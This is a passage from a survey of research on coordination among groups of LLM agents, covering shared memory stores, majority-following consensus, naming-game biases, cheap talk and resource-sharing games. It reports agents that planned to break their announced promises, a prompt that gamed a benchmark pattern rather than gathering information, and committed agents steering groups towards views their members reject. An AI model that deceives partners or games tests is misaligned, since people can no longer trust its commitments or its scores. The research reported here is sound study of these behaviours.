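| Model | Valid worlds | One or both of the pair wrote | An agent read another's entry | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 | 49 | 45 | 15 |
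| GPT-5.4 mini | 49 | 34 | 26 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller of the two Anthropic models, coordinated in every valid world, while Claude Sonnet 5 almost never did. The main difference was whether agents wrote down their half. When the researchers put both halves into the store beforehand, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved all 50 worlds and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 48. A model that seems unable to coordinate may therefore just be failing to save its work, and may use other agents' results as soon as it finds them.

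Waseem's rerun of the main study, with the original prompts, gave a similar pattern. The main exception was GPT-5.4 mini, whose agents read each other's entries in 7 of 28 worlds, compared with 26 of 49 in Abrahamsson's runs. The rerun gave no usable comparison for GPT-5.4 because Waseem's program rejected badly formatted replies in 49 of its 50 worlds. In an earlier version with Waseem's own wording, GPT-6 Astra's pairs succeeded in only 13 of 50 worlds, but that version also used a lower reasoning setting, so the wording may not be the cause. The two researchers belong to the same group, and Abrahamsson had seen some of Waseem's early figures before most of the original runs. The tests of the private store and the clause are more reliable because both researchers had fixed the plan before either ran them.

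### Using a result without meaning to share it

Abrahamsson and colleagues distinguish using another agent's output from intending to communicate. The private-store test shows that agents used each other's results. It also counts against the idea that they wrote to inform a partner, because GPT-6 Astra's pairs wrote about equally often when nobody else could see the store, as if they were keeping notes for themselves. But the agents had no way of knowing whether the store was shared, so the test can't show what they would do if they knew another agent could read what they wrote.

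The agents' written reasoning rarely mentions a partner either. Of the 381 paired agents in the main study that read another agent's entry, 21 mentioned someone else. For example, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent expected a value to be "in the cache from another worker". None of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents among them did so. Most agents seem to have looked up C_A because the task named it.

Counting how often agents read each other's entries can also mislead. In the version with Waseem's wording, GPT-5 nano's agents read each other's entries in 17 worlds but never solved the joint task. In most cases, agents had chosen the same generic names, such as "calc" and "temp", and an agent trying to read back its own entry got the one that had overwritten it.

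The task made coordination easy by giving both agents the names C_A and C_B, and every agent in a world was a copy of the same model. Agents from different developers might save the same number under names that their partners would never look up. The study still gives people who run agents a reason to treat any shared cache or scratch folder as a communication channel. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating these stores where sharing isn't intended, and otherwise logging who wrote each entry.

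### Machines that outlast their makers

Pal, Wang and Buehler (2026) studied larger groups in SwarmWorld, a simulated world in which agents leave behind working devices. The news site Soha describes a map of 72 by 54 squares with resources such as chitin, cellulose and algae, and regular droughts, storms and pollution. The 200 agents started out equal, without assigned roles. They had to gather materials, experiment, build devices and write programs to control them, to help the environment better withstand these disasters.

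The experiment had four conditions:

| Condition | What agents could do |
|---|---|
| Full culture | Talk, post notes, teach, trade and change each other's programs |
| No communication | Observe earlier devices and copy their programs, but not talk, post notes, teach or trade |
| No explicit culture | See physical changes, such as a new machine or a shrinking resource, but not copy programs or inherit skills |
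| Independent search | Work alone, with 100 agents in 100 separate worlds; the best result on each measure counted |

Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) reports that most reuse of technology began with an agent observing a device rather than with a conversation. Devices stayed in place and kept running their programs, so later agents could learn from them without meeting their makers. For example, one agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another copied the program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in its own device to compare the two.

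The agents also specialised. Some travelled widely and experimented, while others stayed near the devices to build and maintain them. Individual agents changed roles over time.

Pal and colleagues then removed all the agents and exposed the abandoned machines to more droughts, storms and pollution. The score was the total service the machines maintained. Worlds without explicit culture averaged 0.0446, about 25% more than the 0.0356 from independent search.

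Agents in this condition could neither talk nor copy programs, so the 25% gain must come from something simpler than inherited programs, such as seeing where machines already stood in the shared world. Some of the gain may be due to the number of builders, since a total score favours a world with many builders over one with a single builder.

Envisioning also reports that agents searching independently remained competitive at producing the single best device. Downes (2026) quotes Pal and colleagues' conclusion that the experiments support "a bounded form of swarm advantage", which is greatest when a group has to build and maintain a whole set of technologies. Talking, teaching and copying increased collaboration, but whether they improved results depended on the measure and the length of time.

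### Records that decay

SwarmWorld's devices stayed in place after their makers had gone. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, instead made the record wear away. They ran groups of three agents for 100 cycles. The agents forgot everything after each cycle and began the next with the instruction "Explore and play!", the cycle number and a request to continue their work. They could send each other messages and write to a shared text store, but both kinds of text decayed. The chance that a letter or digit was corrupt depended on the text's age *a* in cycles, roughly as

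*p*(*a*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − 10)/2)).

This chance was about 3% after three cycles and 50% after ten. The system deleted a text once the chance passed 95%, at about 16 cycles, so older texts survived only if an agent had written them down again.

The groups dealt with decay in three main ways. Some kept adding to a few large entries, and 38–52% of the stored text they read was corrupt. Others wrote a new set of entries each cycle, named after the cycle number, and read them in the next cycle. This kept the corrupt share to 5–18%. Two groups put much of their content into entry names, which did not decay, and one of these groups created 1,690 different names.

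Invented names such as "Ghost-Orchard" stayed in use for at least 20 cycles, and some lasted almost a whole run. Jones and Hauert excluded names that appeared in more than one run, because a model might simply tend to produce them. They call the result culture in the anthropologist Dan Sperber's sense, in which people rebuild an idea each time they pass it on instead of copying it exactly.

Jones and Hauert's ten runs show that a group can keep a theme going longer than any agent or entry lasts. The agents had no task on which they could be scored, so the runs don't show whether the group became better at anything. Every run included decay, so it is unclear whether decay caused the agents to organise their records.

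### What an ant algorithm could reproduce

Putting a language model inside an ant algorithm doesn't by itself add an ability. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025) replaces the steps of ant colony optimisation with separate prompts for choosing the short or long path, updating the pheromone and applying evaporation. An ordinary program does the same arithmetic faster and without mistakes. *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (2025) similarly uses GPT-4o prompts in place of fixed rules for foraging ants and flocking birds.

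Simple rules could also produce SwarmWorld's division into explorers and builders. In some models of insect colonies, each worker takes up a job once the need for it exceeds the worker's own threshold, and the threshold falls with practice, so workers that start out identical become specialists. Simple builders that react to existing machines might also achieve the 25% gain from sharing a world, but the experiment doesn't test this because all four conditions use language models.

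An ant algorithm could not have copied the humidity program, because it has no way to inspect a device and reuse its design. An evolutionary algorithm could copy the program, randomly change 0.35 to 0.50 and keep the change if it helped. But, like sequential Monte Carlo, it would need a programmer to supply definitions in advance, while the LLM agents wrote and modified programs themselves.

In Jones and Hauert's store, a program that recopied every entry every few cycles could keep a name in use indefinitely. But it would also copy any damage to the entries, whereas a language model can often restore a word with a few wrong letters. The program also couldn't summarise or continue a story.

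Pheromone would be of little use in the Tampere task, where an agent needs one particular number, not the most popular option. Two short Linda programs could solve it. Each would put its half into the tuple space and request the other half. Linda's request waits for a match, so neither program would need a reminder to look again. GPT-6 Astra did need that reminder, but no programmer had to tell it which number to share or where to find the other.

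## Reaching agreement in large populations

A large group of LLM agents can settle on one option if its members can see what others have chosen. For example, the agents of a thousand firms might write dates in a shared delivery file, where "7/10" can mean 7 October or July 10. Either reading works as long as all the agents use it. No manager decides, and no agent has a reason to prefer one format. Agents in a large group can change their choices many times, whereas two strangers may get only one try at guessing each other's format.

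### Two meaningless options

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) reduced this problem to a choice between two letters. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

Half of the agents in a group started with the letter k and half with z. At each turn, a program picked one agent at random, showed it the current choices of all the others and told it to reply with the option it wanted to support. The list gave the others random names such as "X7v" and called them "your friends". The agent had no memory of earlier turns and couldn't see its own current choice. It received no instruction to agree with anyone and no reward for doing so. The program stopped when everyone agreed or when the agents had averaged ten turns each. It also swapped the two letters at random throughout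 to cancel out any preference a model had for one of them.

Groups of 50 GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agents agreed completely in all 20 runs, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved towards agreement but didn't reach it in time.

The weaker models could tell which letter was more common. When De Marzo and colleagues asked for the most frequent letter in a list of 51, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku were both right 95% of the time. On nearly evenly split lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo (80%) did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo (75%). The agents in the unsuccessful groups could therefore identify the majority but had little tendency to join it.

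### The majority force

Let *N*₊ be the number of agents that support the first option, *N*₋ the number that support the second, and *N* the size of the group. The group's average opinion is

*m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋) / *N*,

which is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½ [ 1 + tanh(*βm*) ].

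Here tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force *β* measures how strongly an agent is drawn to the option most of the group holds.

Suppose 60 of 100 agents support the first option, so *m* = 0.2, and the majority force is 2. Then *βm* = 0.4 and tanh(0.4) is about 0.38, so the next agent chooses the first option with probability ½ × 1.38 = 0.69. The table gives the same probability for other values:

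| Majority force | When 60% support the option | When 90% support it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 83% |
| 2 | 69% | 96% |
| 4 | 83% | 99.8% |

A majority grows only if the probability that the next agent joins it is greater than its current share of the group. With a majority force of 1, agents join a 60% majority about 60% of the time, so it doesn't grow, and a 90% majority shrinks. With a majority force of 2, both majorities grow, so a small chance lead can spread through the group.

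Physicists use the same formula for magnets. In the Curie–Weiss model, each atom in a piece of metal points up or down and tends to line up with all the others, while heat makes it flip at random. The majority force *β* corresponds to the inverse of the temperature. About as many atoms point up as down when the metal is hot (*β* below 1), but one direction begins to dominate when it cools past a critical point (*β* = 1).

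### Why a large group may not finish

A dominant option is not yet full agreement. The group settles where the majority attracts new choices at exactly its own share, which happens when

*m* = tanh(*βm*).

With a majority force of 2, support settles around *m* ≈ 0.96, or about 98%. In a group of 50, this leaves one dissenter on average, and before long there will be none for a moment. In a group of 1,000, it leaves about 21 dissenters, who are extremely unlikely to all hold the majority view at the same moment.

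The average number of dissenters is roughly *N*e^(−2*β*), which drops below one when *β* is greater than ½ ln *N*. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations. It rises with the size of the group, while for most models the majority force falls as the list of other agents gets longer. The critical group size is where the two meet:

| Model | Critical group size | Majority force needed at that size |
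|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 | not reached |

Beyond the critical size, the expected time to agreement grows exponentially with the number of agents. De Marzo and colleagues also let groups that failed to agree split into their two camps, and each camp then faced a new choice. A group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents kept splitting until the subgroups were small enough to agree. One stable subgroup had 25 members, which is consistent with the estimated limit of 30.

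The figures for the largest groups are less certain, since De Marzo and colleagues timed only one GPT-4 Turbo group with 1,000 agents. The ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and models with better scores on a general knowledge test usually had larger critical sizes, so current models may well have larger ones still. The formula fit GPT-3.5 Turbo poorly, according to the preprint, although De Marzo told ScienceAlert, in *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, that every model they tested followed it. Llama 3 70B departed from the curve with two of five alternative wordings of the prompt. When the labels were "yes" and "no", the agents preferred "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer described their choices.

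### The comparison with Dunbar's number

The claim that agents coordinate "beyond human scale" rests on Dunbar's number, an estimate by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar of how many stable relationships a person can maintain. De Marzo and colleagues use a value of about 200 for people. Maintaining relationships means remembering who helped whom, who quarrelled and whom to trust. The agents received a complete, up-to-date list of everyone's choices and picked a letter, without maintaining any relationships.

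Nobody gave a thousand people the same list, so the study doesn't show that people would do worse. De Marzo also warns against reading too much into the result, calling majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself" in an interview with Dolan (*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, 2026).

### Agreement from meetings in pairs

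Agents can also reach agreement without seeing the whole group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used a naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. At each step, two randomly chosen agents out of 24 each name one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, including both players' choices, but its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a population. It therefore has a reason only to match its current partner.

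All four models nevertheless produced group-wide conventions. Several letters were about equally common at first, until one spread through the whole group. Three of the models took no more than 15 rounds of 24 meetings to agree, while Llama 2 70B, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, after about as many rounds as the smaller groups.

De Marzo and colleagues, by contrast, found that agreement became harder as groups grew. Their agents had no memory and had to read a list that grew with the group, while an agent in the naming game always deals with one partner at a time and remembers five meetings. The critical group size therefore applies to one way of presenting the choice and is not a general limit on groups of LLM agents.

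In the naming game, any agent can meet any other, but deployed agents would often deal with the same few partners. *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games* shows that very simple agents placed on a grid still reach consensus, but only as local areas of agreement gradually grow and merge. So two neighbouring groups of firms could use different date formats for a long time.

### Biases that appear during the game

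Some letters won far more often than others, although all are equally good. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. They asked Llama 3.1 70B for its first choice 10,000 times and found no clear preference, with 50.8% for M. Its second choices were also balanced. By the third meeting, 56.3% of choices were M, and each success with M made the agents more likely to use it again.

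The model reacted differently to the two letters after failures. An agent that played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. If the model treated both letters alike, swapping them in this history would have made the agent choose Q 85% of the time, but when Ashery and colleagues did this, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that no agent shows individually, which is true of an agent's first choice. But a single agent also reacts unevenly to failure, and a tester could find this by giving one agent various histories. The group produces those histories and builds on the small differences between them.

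In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested every possible history. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different states. They recorded the model's probabilities for each state, then ran the game from this table without calling the model again. The results closely matched games played by the model itself, and the method made much larger groups practical to simulate.

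They used pairs of socially loaded words, such as "White" and "African", and found that the bias grew with the group. GPT-4o was close to neutral between these two words in its first choice. These are the shares of its groups that settled on "African", among groups that reached agreement:

| Number of agents | Share that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
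| 1,000 | 100% |

Chance early on can lead a small group to agree on either word. As groups get larger, the effects of chance average out, and a slight bias towards one word determines which word the group adopts. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

Interaction could reverse a preference. Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay" in their first choice, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For two of the 11 word pairs, large Llama groups kept using both words. The words had no context in the game, so a group's choice of "African" does not express a view about anyone. Testing an agent's first choice or running a trial with ten agents therefore does not reliably predict what a thousand agents will do.

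### How few agents can overturn a convention

Once a group had agreed, it normally kept its convention. Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the other name. If there were too few of them, the group continued with a mixture of names. If the share of committed agents exceeded a threshold, called the critical mass, the other agents switched to the committed agents' name.

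Laboratory experiments with people have found a critical mass of about 25%, and theoretical models predict 10% to 40%. For LLM agents, the critical mass ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48 Llama 3 70B agents) to 67% (a majority, 16 agents in a group of 24 Llama 2 70B agents).

Much of this range comes from the collective bias. A committed group needs few members if it promotes the name that the others already tend towards, and many if it promotes the less favoured one. Llama 3.1 70B groups that started with the less favoured name abandoned it without any committed agents. The 2% figure therefore shows that weak conventions are vulnerable, and doesn't mean that one committed agent can change any convention.

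Reversing a change in a group's opinion may be harder than causing it. Dolan describes a follow-up preprint by De Marzo's group, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), which used 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as environmental policy. The agents had their own preferences but still tended to follow the majority. A few committed agents could turn a group towards a position its members would individually reject, and the group stayed there after the committed agents left.

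Adding a constant preference *h* to the earlier formula illustrates why:

*P*(*m*) = ½ [ 1 + tanh(*βm* + *h*) ].

With *β* = 3 and *h* = −0.5, an agent in an evenly split group chooses the disliked option 27% of the time. If 90% of the group already supports that option, the agent chooses it 98% of the time. By then the ordinary agents sustain the majority by influencing one another, so it persists even though the agents who started the change are gone.

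### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Following the majority does no harm when the options are equally good, but it can make a group abandon the correct answer when there is one. A second preprint described by Dolan repeats the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people gave obviously wrong answers about the length of a line because others in the room had done so. The models always answered correctly on their own but often gave way when told that a group had chosen the wrong line. They gave way more often if the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" than if it consisted of "kids" or "chatbots".

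In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied groups in which each agent also has some evidence of its own. The group must identify a country from its flag, but each agent sees only a small piece. In the basic version, agents meet in pairs. One names a country, with or without a reason, and the other adds the message to a memory that holds up to eight. The researchers count a group as agreed if at least 85% of its members name the same country, and as polarised if it doesn't reach that threshold and two countries each have at least a quarter of the votes.

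Groups of GPT-4o agents did better after talking than their members had done alone. Their accuracy was highest with 16 agents and declined in larger groups. The larger groups agreed on wrong answers less often, but they increasingly split between the right country and another plausible country.

In one example the flag was French, with blue, white and red stripes. Peru's flag has red, white and red stripes, so a piece that shows only white and red fits both countries. Four agents together had too little evidence to decide. Sixteen agents correctly agreed on France, but 64 agents split between France and Peru. A larger group has more members who see blue, but also more who see only white and red. Those who see only white and red can keep confirming one another's guess.

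When every agent could see all the others' current answers, advice on how to use those answers raised the average share of correct final answers from 54% to 81%. When the agents met in pairs, moderate encouragement to rely on others helped most, because stronger encouragement also spread mistakes. The best size of 16 applies to one older model and one guessing game, and other tasks may have a different best size or none.

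### A hundred copies are not a hundred opinions

Agreement among many people is usually good evidence because they make different mistakes. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single voter.

Copies of one language model fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging the estimates of *N* agents then reduces random error as much as averaging

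*N* / ( 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ* )

independent agents would. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 4.8. Adding more copies can never raise it above 1/*ρ*, which is five. An observer who sees a hundred agents agree may therefore be looking at the equivalent of five opinions, even before the agents have influenced one another.

The flag game gives some evidence that correlated errors matter. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 recognised about equally many flags alone, but they made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong answers usually fitted the piece of the flag it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country that the piece ruled out. Teams of eight that mixed the two models scored higher than teams made up of only one model. However, Pavlova and Tanaka didn't isolate the effect of correlated errors, and the two models also responded differently to messages.

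Mixing different models doesn't always help a group coordinate. Tessera and colleagues found that mixed teams were worse at joint actions than teams made up of copies of one model, and Maini and colleagues found no benefit from mixing in their number-guessing game. Variety should help most when a group is pooling evidence, but it can hurt when members mainly have to predict one another.

### Ninety thousand agents on a social network

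The groups in these experiments had one question to settle and an orderly way to exchange answers. Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents can post, comment and vote, had neither. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) analyses an archive of 90,704 agents and more than 2.7 million interactions from three weeks in early 2026.

Most of the agents (93.5%) were in a low-activity group at the edge of the network. Yee and Koh searched 60,045 technical discussions for signs of joint problem-solving. Only 164 met their criteria of at least three agents, five comments, half an hour of discussion and a technical keyword. They scored each of these from 0 to 1, and 11 (6.7%) reached 0.5.

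Similar threads with a single agent scored 0.88 standard deviations higher, a large difference. But Yee and Koh caution that long discussions among several agents may concern harder problems, so the comparison doesn't show that working together made the results worse. The score is also crude. Seventy percent of it depends on whether a discussion contains code and whether that code includes tests and is valid Python. The rest depends on the length and emotional tone of the comments. A group that correctly diagnosed a fault in plain English could score no more than 0.3.

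Yee and Koh also traced how phrases spread, but counted two agents as sharing a phrase if they used the same two words in a row, which can easily happen by chance. The archive doesn't record which model each agent used. It shows that tens of thousands of agents in one place don't automatically become a working team, but not how well they would coordinate if someone gave them a common task.

### What the language model contributes

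Programs much simpler than language models also reach agreement. In the voter model, each agent copies the opinion of another agent chosen at random, and a finite group in which everyone can meet eventually reaches a single opinion. *Strategies for fast convergence in semiotic dynamics* describes a naming game in which 2,000 agents follow a few fixed rules to invent names for an object and settle on one. In *Effective norm emergence in cell systems under limited communication*, groups of 100 to 1,000 trained agents agreed on one of ten actions, and group size made little difference.

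A programmer could solve De Marzo and colleagues' task with one line of code that makes each agent choose whatever most of the others have chosen. A group of 1,000 such agents would agree after about seven rounds on average, as soon as every agent on the losing side had taken a turn. These groups would have no critical size, while GPT-4o groups have trouble beyond about 80 agents. The strong reading, that earlier agents lacked the ability, is therefore clearly false for this task, and the language model is also slower, more expensive and less reliable than the one-line rule.

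Flint and colleagues' method supports the same point. Once they had recorded the model's 1,365 sets of probabilities in a table, they could run the game without the model. The probabilities came from the model and captured reactions nobody had designed. The standard naming game can strengthen a preference that agents already have but, unlike groups of LLM agents, it can't create one among neutral agents or reverse an existing one.

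The language model's advantage over a voter program is that it needs less setup. Nobody programmed GPT-4 Turbo to follow majorities, but it did so whether the prompt was about opinions or about which group to join on a social network. With a voter program, someone would need to define the options and connect the program to each new setting. Xi and colleagues saw this generality in language models, and it supports the middle reading.

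An LLM agent can also consider what the options mean. If one entry in the delivery file reads "25/12", the agent can infer that whoever wrote it puts the day first, even if most of the other entries are ambiguous. A program that only counts formats would need a special rule for this. The letter games can't test that ability, because their designers deliberately chose options that gave the agents nothing to reason about.

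## Bargaining and keeping agreements

The firms that share a delivery file all gain from settling on one date format, but agents often work for people whose interests differ more. A buyer wants a low price and a seller a high one, and either may gain by breaking a promise after the other has relied on it. Their agents have to find terms that both accept, and then each needs a reason to keep to them.

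### When talk that binds nobody helps

Economists call messages that cost nothing and bind nobody cheap talk. Suppose the courier's agent and the bakery's agent exchange messages, then act at the same time. In one game, they agree to meet at one of two loading gates. In another, each promises to send the other its road reports. Each starts with 1 point, and sending reports costs the sender 1 point and brings the receiver 2. The table gives the courier's points first:

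| What the agents do | Meeting at a gate | Sharing road reports |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their word | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only the courier breaks its word | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Only the bakery breaks its word | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Both break their word | 2, 2 (at the other gate) | 1, 1 |

Once the courier and the bakery have agreed on the north gate, neither can gain by going to the south gate alone, so each has good reason to believe the other. In the game with the road reports, the courier earns 3 points instead of 2 by breaking its promise if the bakery keeps its own, and 1 instead of 0 if the bakery doesn't. A selfish agent would therefore make the promise and break it, so the bakery learns nothing from the promise. This second game is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does.

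Many real cases lie between these two. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the theory that cheap talk can carry information when the agents' interests are similar enough, but that it is always possible for everyone to ignore it.

LLM agents differ in how they treat such messages. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models play six games for ten rounds each, and recorded each agent's private plan, public announcement and action. When agents broke their word, they had usually planned to do so before the announcement (more than 90% of the time in the conditions with the most deception). The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which created gaps in their earnings that lasted from the first round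 to the last. Agents can therefore understand an announcement and still disagree about whether it is binding.

### What language models add to negotiation

Earlier negotiating programs bargained over issues their designers had listed, such as the price in an auction. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues trained neural networks to bargain in English, but only over how to divide a few books, hats and balls.

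An LLM agent can add an issue during the negotiation. Suppose the courier asks £40 for a delivery at six in the morning and the bakery offers £30. The bakery's agent could propose £36 for delivery by seven, or £32 for delivery by eight if the Mill Road bridge is closed. It can also give a reason, for example that the ovens go on at seven. The courier's agent might then suggest leaving the flour in a locked store the evening before, which could suit both firms better than any price for a morning delivery.

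In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) expect a similar benefit in shopping. A business may not list every version of a product on its website, so a customer would have to phone to ask about the others. Agents can have that conversation with little effort.

As with formal messages, the strong reading applies only to terms that nobody foresaw. Such terms are also harder to enforce. A program can check whether a payment of £36 arrived, but somebody has to judge whether a bridge shut to lorries but open to vans counts as "closed". Most experiments avoid this difficulty by fixing what the agents bargain over, so they mostly test whether agents reach and keep an agreement rather than how inventive its terms are.

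### Five agents and a lake

Much of this research starts from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good.

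The agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If each takes 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, which is less than the 60 needed for each to take 12 again.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Most of the smaller models ruined the resource in the first month.

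When Piatti and colleagues stopped agents running on the four most successful models from talking to each other, overuse rose by 22%. The agents had mostly used their conversations to agree on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Negotiation made up 54% of what they wrote, sharing information 45%, and excuses and punishments together only 1%. The conversations probably helped, even though the agreements weren't binding, because catches were public and every agent needed the lake's fish to last, so even a selfish agent had some reason to keep to the limit.

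Many of the failures may have come from poor calculation instead of greed. When models chose a catch on their own, they picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups survived four months longer on average. They meant the sentence to prompt a moral question, "What if everybody does that?", but it also gave the agents the number they had trouble working out. The experiment doesn't show whether the question or the number helped.

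The agreements were fragile when a newcomer joined. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to develop a norm before a fifth arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average amount each agent gathered fell by nearly half. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reversed the task so that agents had to remove harmful rubbish together. The agents' behaviour was less stable than in the original task, and some became unpredictable after a steady start.

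### Hundreds of agents that cannot talk

Hundreds of assistants that share an online service may have no way to negotiate, whereas five agents that share a lake can discuss how to use it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the larger case in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. Some prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", and others for a selfish one, with words such as "opportunistic". The programs received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round and, in one game, the amount of the resource left.

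In one of the three games, each player either keeps a point or contributes it to a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally. With *n* players, a contributor gets back 2/*n* of a point, so contributing costs

1 − 2/*n*.

An agent that contributes loses half a point in a group of four and 0.97 of a point in a group of 64. Yet everyone earns 2 points if all contribute and only 1 if nobody does.

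Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who copied one another's choice of model and attitude. In each generation, user *i* looked at a random user *j* and copied that user's choice with probability

1 / ( 1 + e^(−(*πⱼ* − *πᵢ*)) ),

where *πᵢ* and *πⱼ* are the two users' earnings on a scale from 0 to 1. Users were therefore more likely to copy someone who had earned more. The table shows the situation after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

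| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if half contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource that regrows | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish strategies spread because a player that doesn't cooperate usually earns more than the cooperators in its group, so others copy it. Small groups offer some protection. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of collective users, who do well and attract imitators. In groups of 64 this practically never happens. Welfare can fall without any agent becoming greedier, because users choose which strategies to adopt.

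The exact figures depend on how strongly users respond to differences in earnings, but Willis and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they varied this. They used cheap models with little reasoning and kept each program fixed. Since the agents couldn't talk, the results don't show whether conversations like those at the lake could have stopped the decline.

### Finding out something for someone else

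A promise to share information is especially hard to enforce because the other side may never learn whether the one who promised made the effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) models this problem as a two-agent game. Each agent chooses from a few options whose values it can see, but one of them is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and it must pay a fee and give up an easy reward from its own task to do so. It can then post a warning on a shared board. The team succeeds if each agent's final choice is its best safe option.

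Malenfant measures separately whether agents acquire the information, tell the other agent and use what they are told. One experiment isolates the first step by giving the agent a scripted partner that does everything else correctly. Team success is worth 1 point in total, of which the agent receives a share *α*. Looking costs a fee *k* plus the 0.35 points the agent would have earned from its own task, so its private gain is

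*α* − 0.35 − *k*.

With a fee of 0.10, a selfish agent should look only if it gets more than 45% of the reward, even though the pair gains 0.55 points however they split it.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation closely, always looking when its share was just above the boundary and never when its share was just below. Claude Fable 5 looked in 98% of the cases where looking lost it points and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46%, though both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of their explanations, they acknowledged the loss but gave priority to the other agent's safety. An agent's willingness to help therefore can't be inferred from how well it understands the incentives.

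Being willing to look wasn't enough to succeed either. When the agents played the whole game themselves and looking was free, Fable 5 looked 56% of the time, but its teams never succeeded. Opus 4.8 always looked, and its teams succeeded 93% of the time.

The separate measures also showed that agents could succeed with almost no cooperation. An automatic method for improving prompts raised the success rate of Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, from 22% to 100%, while the share of agents that looked fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the standard version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the new prompt relied on this pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. He then designed another method that rewards agents for information that helps. With it, Muse Spark 1.1 and Opus 4.8 completed all three steps, but three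 small open models still had trouble using the warnings they received.

### A market of four hundred agents

In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, 100 agents shop for customers and 300 agents represent restaurants or building contractors. A shopping agent searches for businesses, asks about prices and extras, receives offers and pays. A customer who wants a certain dish and live music gains

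*V* − *P*

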